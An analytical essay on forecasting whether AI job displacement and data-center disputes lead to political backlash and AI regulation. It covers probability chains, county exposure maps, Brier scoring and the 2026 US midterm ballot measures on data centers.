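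But the links are unlikely to be independent. A recession could increase layoffs, make people angrier about them and persuade a party to campaign on AI, all in the same year. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be favorable to a backlash, giving each link a probability of 0.95, or unfavorable, giving each link 0.65. The average for each link is 0.8, so the whole chain would have a probability of 33% if the links were independent. With shared conditions, the probability is (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2, or 44%. Shared causes therefore make a backlash more likely than simple multiplication implies, and they also make the outcome more likely to be either a large backlash or almost none.

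The chain gives only the probability that local job losses will lead to AI regulation. Legislators can also pass it for other reasons, such as concern about children or electricity prices, so neither figure is the overall probability that AI regulation will pass.

### Voters who react before losing anything

The trade studies related votes mainly to imports that had already arrived, but many voters expect AI to take jobs it has not yet taken. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expect it to increase them. Among AI experts, 39% expect a reduction and 19% expect an increase.

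Expecting to lose a job can change someone's life before the loss happens. A programmer who doubts she will still have her salary in five years may decide not to buy a house, and her fear may affect her vote even while her county's unemployment rate stays low. Labroots' *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026) describes surveys in which German and Austrian researchers linked the belief that AI is replacing jobs to lower trust in democracy.

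But warnings do not always produce fear. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which people read that experts expected machines to replace workers in many professions. The predicted date varied between groups. Every version made people more aware of automation, but only the one that gave 2060 significantly increased worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggest that participants may have found a distant date more credible than a near one.

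*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how voters might respond to AI, treats actual job losses as necessary for a backlash. It predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. Such a rise would put more than three million more people out of work, over 25 times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to October 2026. The threshold makes this prediction useful, though forecasters would have to define in advance how to measure public blame.

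Anticipation also makes the regional method harder to use. Researchers test an exposure map on elections that AI could not have influenced, but they cannot use an election held before any layoffs if voters already feared them. And if exposed workers change their votes when they first hear about the threat, the layoffs themselves may move fewer votes than the experience of trade suggests.

### Forecasts of public concern so far

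The first forecasts of how much Americans would worry about AI were poor. In a survey for 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, predicted AI progress and its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem was 2%. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% in 2024. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for the median forecast.

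The forecasters overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow, but they did not overestimate AI in general. Their forecasts were close on several tests of AI ability and too low on revenue. They expected three leading developers to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of those who predicted the highest levels of concern had expected AI to affect the job market. But Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number, so the survey may be weak evidence of how they reasoned.

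In July 2026, the estimate from 96 forecasters on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* was that 11.7% would name AI or technology in January 2028. That is more than twenty times Gallup's July figure, with 18 months to reach it. Public concern about an issue can rise that quickly, but a forecaster should explain what would cause such an increase.

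### A procedure for testing the map

Forecasters should choose an exposure score and publish it before the election, because the choice can affect the result. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) used three existing measures (the 2023 task ratings, Webb's patent score and Anthropic's usage data) to examine firms' job advertisements after the release of the programming tool Claude Code 2.0. Once the analysis included a new measure of exposure to AI agents, none of the three had an effect that was significant at the 5% level. The new measure remained significant at the 1% level after six and nine months.

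Forecasters can reasonably adopt a better score as the technology changes, but not after seeing the votes. If ten independent scores had no connection with voting, there would still be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, warned in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* that people predict poorly but have "a great deal of confidence in the explanations we construct after the fact".

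The outcome needs an equally exact definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a median probability of 50% that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models. Without that condition, people could have disagreed about whether the event had occurred.

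The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted more vaguely that opposition to data centers would "sway" certain elections in 2026. It later graded the prediction as partly correct because critics of data centers had won primaries, though the effect on the general election was still unresolved. Whether such a prediction counts as correct can depend entirely on which outcome is measured. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that 1% of voters in a poll after the November midterms named AI as what drove their vote, while opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

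Next, the forecaster needs a baseline to beat. A model using each county's past votes, education and population density may already predict most of what an exposure map predicts, since exposed jobs cluster in educated cities. The forecaster can fit this model with and without exposure, then compare the errors on data that neither version has used. If exposure lowers the average squared error from 9.0 to 8.9, or about 1%, it adds almost nothing to the baseline, even if it predicts well on its own.

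The forecaster can test both models by leaving out whole states, fitting the models on the rest of the country and predicting the missing states. Leaving out random counties would be too easy a test, because they share candidates and local news with neighboring counties used to fit the models. Leaving out whole states still cannot test a forecast of the national change, because every state experienced the same national events. That test requires predicting an election that was not used to fit the model. Few are available, since only one presidential election has taken place since ChatGPT's release.

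Finally, the forecaster should publish probabilities that include uncertainty about the national change. Suppose a proposal to restrict AI needs support from a majority of 100 legislators, each of whom will back it if more than half of their district does. Expected support is 52% in every district, and local causes shift it with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors were independent between districts, about 69 legislators would back the proposal and its passage would be almost certain. But if the forecast also had a national error with a standard deviation of 3 points, a national error of −2 points or worse would defeat the proposal, and the probability of passage would be only about 75%.

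### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. For an event with forecast probability p, it is:

Score = (p − o)²

The outcome, o, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The rule favors forecasters who report their uncertainty honestly, because someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70% and 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

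In this invented example, two models forecast whether each of four zones will swing more than the national average toward candidates who would restrict AI.

| Zone | Baseline forecast | Forecast with exposure | Did it happen? | Baseline score | Score with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| B | 50% | 60% | No | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| C | 40% | 30% | No | 0.16 | 0.09 |
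| D | 70% | 80% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.165 | 0.145 |

Adding exposure improved the average score by about 12%, although it made the forecast for zone B worse. Four zones are far too few to establish that the improvement is real. If zone D had had the opposite outcome, the baseline would have scored better, averaging 0.265 compared with 0.295 with exposure.

If the effect is as weak as 0.5 points, hundreds of zones are too few to test forecasts of which of two zones will swing further. A forecaster who correctly gave the more exposed zone a 53.5% chance would average a Brier score of 0.2488, compared with 0.25 for one who always said 50%. That advantage would reach two standard errors only with more than 3,000 independent pairs of zones, and 722 zones make only 361 separate pairs per election. Forecasters would learn more by predicting the average swing in the most and least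 exposed groups of zones and giving probabilities for the size of the gap between them.

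## The 2026 midterm elections as a test

Forecasters who relied on maps of AI-exposed jobs expected a backlash in places with many office workers. Muro and colleagues pointed to large Democratic cities, and Chakravorti to the suburbs of swing states. In November 2026, the clearest votes against the AI industry came from places where companies wanted to build data centers, many of them small towns in Ohio, Illinois and Maine. Nobody seems to have tested whether counties with more exposed jobs also voted differently, and a large national swing to the Democrats makes any local effect hard to isolate.

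### The ballot measures on data centers

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and opponents of development won 40 of them, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures that voters approved, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have allowed or endorsed data centers, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The developer's deal there had reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still opposed the rezonings, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

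In his tracker of these votes, Lundry counts 46 wins for opponents out of 47, partly because he includes seven moratoriums in Maine. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) also reports 46 of 47, but that is Ballotpedia's total for the year up to mid-November. The choice of count hardly matters, because most results were lopsided. Lundry found the restrictive side won a median of 77%.

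The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of the 430 voters opposed requiring an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot there did not use the words "data center". Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% where the ballot used those words and 64% in the nine measures where it did not. Without Harwood, the other eight would average about 69%, so some of the 12-point gap may not be due to the wording.

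These votes show intense opposition in particular places, but those places are not a representative sample of the country. Only about 260,000 people voted on the measures in Lundry's count. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled for 2026 had reached the ballot through residents' petitions. Towns where few people objected to a data center would not have held a vote.

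The opposition crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event covered by Mills that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly in the places that restricted data centers. Of the 41 measures on Bonatesta's list, 28 were in states that Trump won in 2024, including 21 in Ohio. Opponents of development won every contest except the one in Harwood. Developers build mainly in Republican states, so the larger number of measures in Trump's states does not mean that Republicans object more than Democrats. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* cites research that found 75% of data centers under construction and 80% of those planned are in Republican states. National surveys found that Democrats object more. In one from August, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the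 Midterms*, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their own community.

### Why few people voted on AI but many want it regulated

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people why they had voted as they did, and AI came last, at 1%. But when it asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, as Mills reports.

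These answers are compatible. When people choose the main reason for their vote, they can name only one issue, so an issue that ranked second for every voter would score zero. Someone who voted over the price of groceries may still want AI companies regulated. A ballot measure lets people vote on an issue separately. A Republican in Ohio could vote for the party's candidate for governor and against a data center on the same day, without having to decide which mattered more.

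In exit polls, however, more than half of voters called data centers a top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The question concerned data centers rather than AI, and people can call several issues important. Some voters may have thought of data centers as part of the cost of living. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by MPR News (2026), 77% of Americans were concerned that data centers would raise electricity costs. Lundry concludes that 2026 was an affordability election, in which data centers were the part that voters could see. If he is right, the 1% figure understates the influence of data centers, but that influence came from electricity bills rather than fear of losing work.

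Suppose that few voters in a hypothetical district treat AI as a priority, so that only 1% of its 100,000 voters choose a candidate because of it, and three quarters of those favor restrictions. The candidate who supports restrictions gains 750 votes and the opponent gains 250, which changes the margin by 500 votes, or half a percentage point. A legislator who ignored the issue would lose the seat because of it only in a very close race. But supporting restrictions also carries little political risk, because most voters agree with them. Wide support therefore makes regulation easier to pass once someone pushes for it, but it doesn't give many legislators a strong reason to lead the effort.

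Voters may also judge candidates by how they handle such complaints. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said in Real Clear Politics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise* that people were not voting for or against data centers but were "concerned about being listened to". Democrats seem to have benefited. They had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In the NBC News poll in March, the parties were almost tied on AI in general. The two polls covered different groups of people and different topics, so they are only weak evidence of a change in opinion.

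### Did support for AI cost incumbents their seats?

Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), using their votes and public statements. The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers who most favored accelerating AI were the most likely to lose.

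The national swing is a simpler explanation. Crust News' *94.8% of U.S. Counties Shifted Away from Trump* (2026) compared votes for Congress in 3,129 counties with the 2024 presidential result. Together, the counties went from favoring Donald Trump by 3.7 points to favoring Democrats by 11.5, a swing of 15.2 points. In such an election, nearly all defeated incumbents will be Republicans. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's data center scale, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so most of the losers would probably have been boosters even if no voter had thought about AI.

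The relevant comparison is with other Republicans, but Newsweek's article gives only party averages, not the share of all House Republicans it rated as boosters. The table shows how the result would look for several possible shares if the 15 losses were unrelated to AI.

| Share of all House Republicans rated as boosters | Expected boosters among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 3% |
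| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 82% |

The finding would be surprising if 60% of House Republicans were boosters but unremarkable if 80% were. Anyone with the full scorecard could calculate that share. A fairer test would compare boosters and non-boosters from equally competitive districts, because incumbents in safe seats rarely lose.

The list of losers was also incomplete. By November 6, Democrats had won 259 House seats, over 40 more than in 2024 (Aronoff, 2026, *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*). The Senate sample is too small to help. Newsweek says two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters but gives the share as 60% instead of 40%. The 60% figure is correct only if it includes Darlene Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek singles out for her donations from the AI industry, not for her score.

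Some campaigns did make data centers an issue. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers. But changing position did not guarantee reelection. Mills reports that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers before the election, but only Shapiro won.

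Even if boosters did lose votes, the losses may have had little to do with jobs. Newsweek found that the two parties' average scores were close on jobs and the economy, safety, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centers.

### Two maps of local exposure

Data centers expose a place to AI differently than office jobs do, because residents may face higher power bills, heavy water use, noise and the loss of farmland whatever work they do. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm when asked to explain their opposition in their own words, and 15% mentioned their quality of life.

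| | AI-exposed jobs | Data center disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Source of exposure | Office tasks that AI can do | Planned buildings, power, water and land |
| Typical places | Manhattan, San Francisco, Seattle | Small towns in Ohio, Illinois and Maine |
| Nevada and North Dakota | Among the least exposed states | Held local votes in 2026 |
| Politics of these places | Mostly Democratic counties | Mostly in states that Trump won |

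The maps overlap in some places. Northern Virginia has a very large concentration of data centers and many office workers, and in the Los Angeles suburb of Alhambra, 83% of voters chose to lock in the city's ban. But a forecaster using only the job map would have had little reason to watch Wilmington or Harwood.

Data center exposure may also be easier to use in a forecast, because it differs more sharply between places. One county may have a huge project and the next none, whereas clerks work almost everywhere. Electricity costs spread further than noise or water use, because every customer of a utility is exposed to higher bills, including those far from the site. A forecaster could therefore measure exposure to these costs by utility. If developers plan data centers that need 500 megawatts in the territory of a utility whose customers now use 2,000, planned demand is 25% of existing demand.

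Miklian (2026) tested some predictors of this kind in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*. He matched 2,191 data center projects with 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties had adopted since 2017, 534 of them in 2026. Local governments were most likely to adopt their first restriction within six months of a project's announcement. Restrictions also became more frequent in counties next to one that had already adopted them. Officials may have copied their neighbors, but neighboring counties also share developers, utilities and local news. Miklian did not compare these predictors with AI job exposure, so his study does not show whether adding job exposure would improve the predictions.

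Job fears may still contribute to the opposition. Persily argued at the Newsweek event that broader anxieties about AI affect how people see data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". If such anxieties are national, they could strengthen opposition wherever a developer applies to build, and opposition would still be concentrated where projects are proposed. Researchers could check whether, among towns with similar projects, opposition is stronger where more people hold exposed jobs. Forty-one ballot measures are probably too few for that test, but Miklian's 603 restrictions might be enough.

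### The county analysis that nobody has published

No published analysis appears to relate county swings in 2026 to AI job exposure. The closest is a memo on data centers by Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, which Fox News described in *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Across 1,540 counties in 16 states, those with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points more toward Democrats than other counties in the same state. Among counties Trump had won by at least 20 points, those where projects were only proposed shifted 1.1 points more, after adjusting for past votes, population, race and whether the county was rural.

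The memo describes this as an association, not proof that data centers changed votes. Even if the effect is real, it is small next to a national swing of about 15 points. Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1% in strongly Republican counties with large data centers, while Democratic totals did not change significantly. Some discontented Republicans may therefore have stayed home instead of switching sides, as voters in places exposed to robots seem to have done.

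Published figures allow a rough check of whether job exposure affected the vote. Political Wire's *Rural Voters in GOP Strongholds Helped Carry Democrats* (2026) quotes The Washington Post as reporting that rural counties swung more than 15 points toward Democrats. These counties have relatively few AI-exposed jobs, yet they moved about as far as the country as a whole. More exposed places therefore cannot have swung much further on average, unless something else moved rural voters by a similar amount. The rural and national figures come from different calculations, and an effect of one or two points could easily be missed.

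A proper test would estimate an equation such as:

Swing_c = a_s + b × J_c + d × D_c + controls + error_c

The coefficient to be estimated is b. Swing_c is the change in county c's Democratic margin, J_c is its AI job exposure in standard deviations, and D_c is 1 if the county has a large data center or a proposed one and 0 otherwise. The term a_s gives each state its own average swing, so that an unusually strong candidate in Texas does not make Texan counties look sensitive to AI. It would also help account for differences in advertising between states, since MPR News reports that ads mentioning data centers were clustered in competitive states.

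Leaving out data centers would bias the estimate of b, the effect of job exposure. Suppose data centers swing a county by 2.2 points, a fifth of counties have them, and jobs in those counties are on average half a standard deviation less exposed to AI than jobs in other counties. The estimate would then be about 0.18 points too low (2.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5). If the true effect were 0.5 points, the estimate would be too low by more than a third.

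Education is a larger problem. Center for American Progress' *Working-Class Voters Shifted Toward Democratic and Independent Candidates* finds such a shift in nearly every Senate race. Counties with many working-class voters tend to have fewer AI-exposed jobs, so this shift could make b negative even if AI had turned office workers against Republicans. Turnout could bias b in the other direction. Educated people vote more reliably in midterms, so counties with many graduates may appear to move toward the Democrats just because some less educated voters stayed home.

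The 2018 midterms are the best earlier election for testing the map, because Trump was also president then and ChatGPT did not exist. If exposed counties moved toward the Democrats between 2016 and 2018, a similar pattern in 2026 would probably reflect education or turnout.

Even a sound estimate of b would describe only one election. Since 2,966 of the 3,129 counties moved toward the Democrats, predicting a Democratic swing would have been right almost everywhere, whether the forecaster chose the most exposed counties or picked them at random. Only a county's swing relative to other counties is informative. The votes on data centers show that a strong backlash does not require displacement first, but the election could not test how displaced workers vote because few people had lost jobs to AI by November 2026.

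### Regulation after the election

Data centers were also the main subject of the proposals that followed. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that newly elected Democratic governors in Georgia, Ohio and Texas had promised moratoriums on new construction. Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, which they last did before the 2010 elections. Four more local votes on data centers were scheduled for December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota. Campaigners in Ohio failed to collect the 413,487 signatures needed to put a statewide ban on large data centers on the 2026 ballot and are aiming for November 2027, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026).

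Most of the ideas in Congress predate the election, and *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes several of them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay for the grid costs they create, and the bipartisan GRID Act would stop new ones that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid. Senate Democrats had blocked a weaker Republican bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called "toothless". The new majorities may struggle to enact any of these proposals while a Republican president is in office.

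None of these proposals directly restricts the replacement of workers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the Newsweek event that young union members in Michigan were afraid of what AI would do to their careers. He mentioned retraining and rules on AI-related layoffs as possible responses, but acknowledged it would be hard to determine when automation had caused a job loss.

Limits on data centers could still protect some jobs by slowing AI down. Cameron cites an analysis by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public skepticism slow the spread of AI and keep its effects on employment manageable. Miklian found that early restrictions were associated with fewer construction starts in the counties that adopted them, but local bans would slow AI less if developers moved their projects elsewhere.
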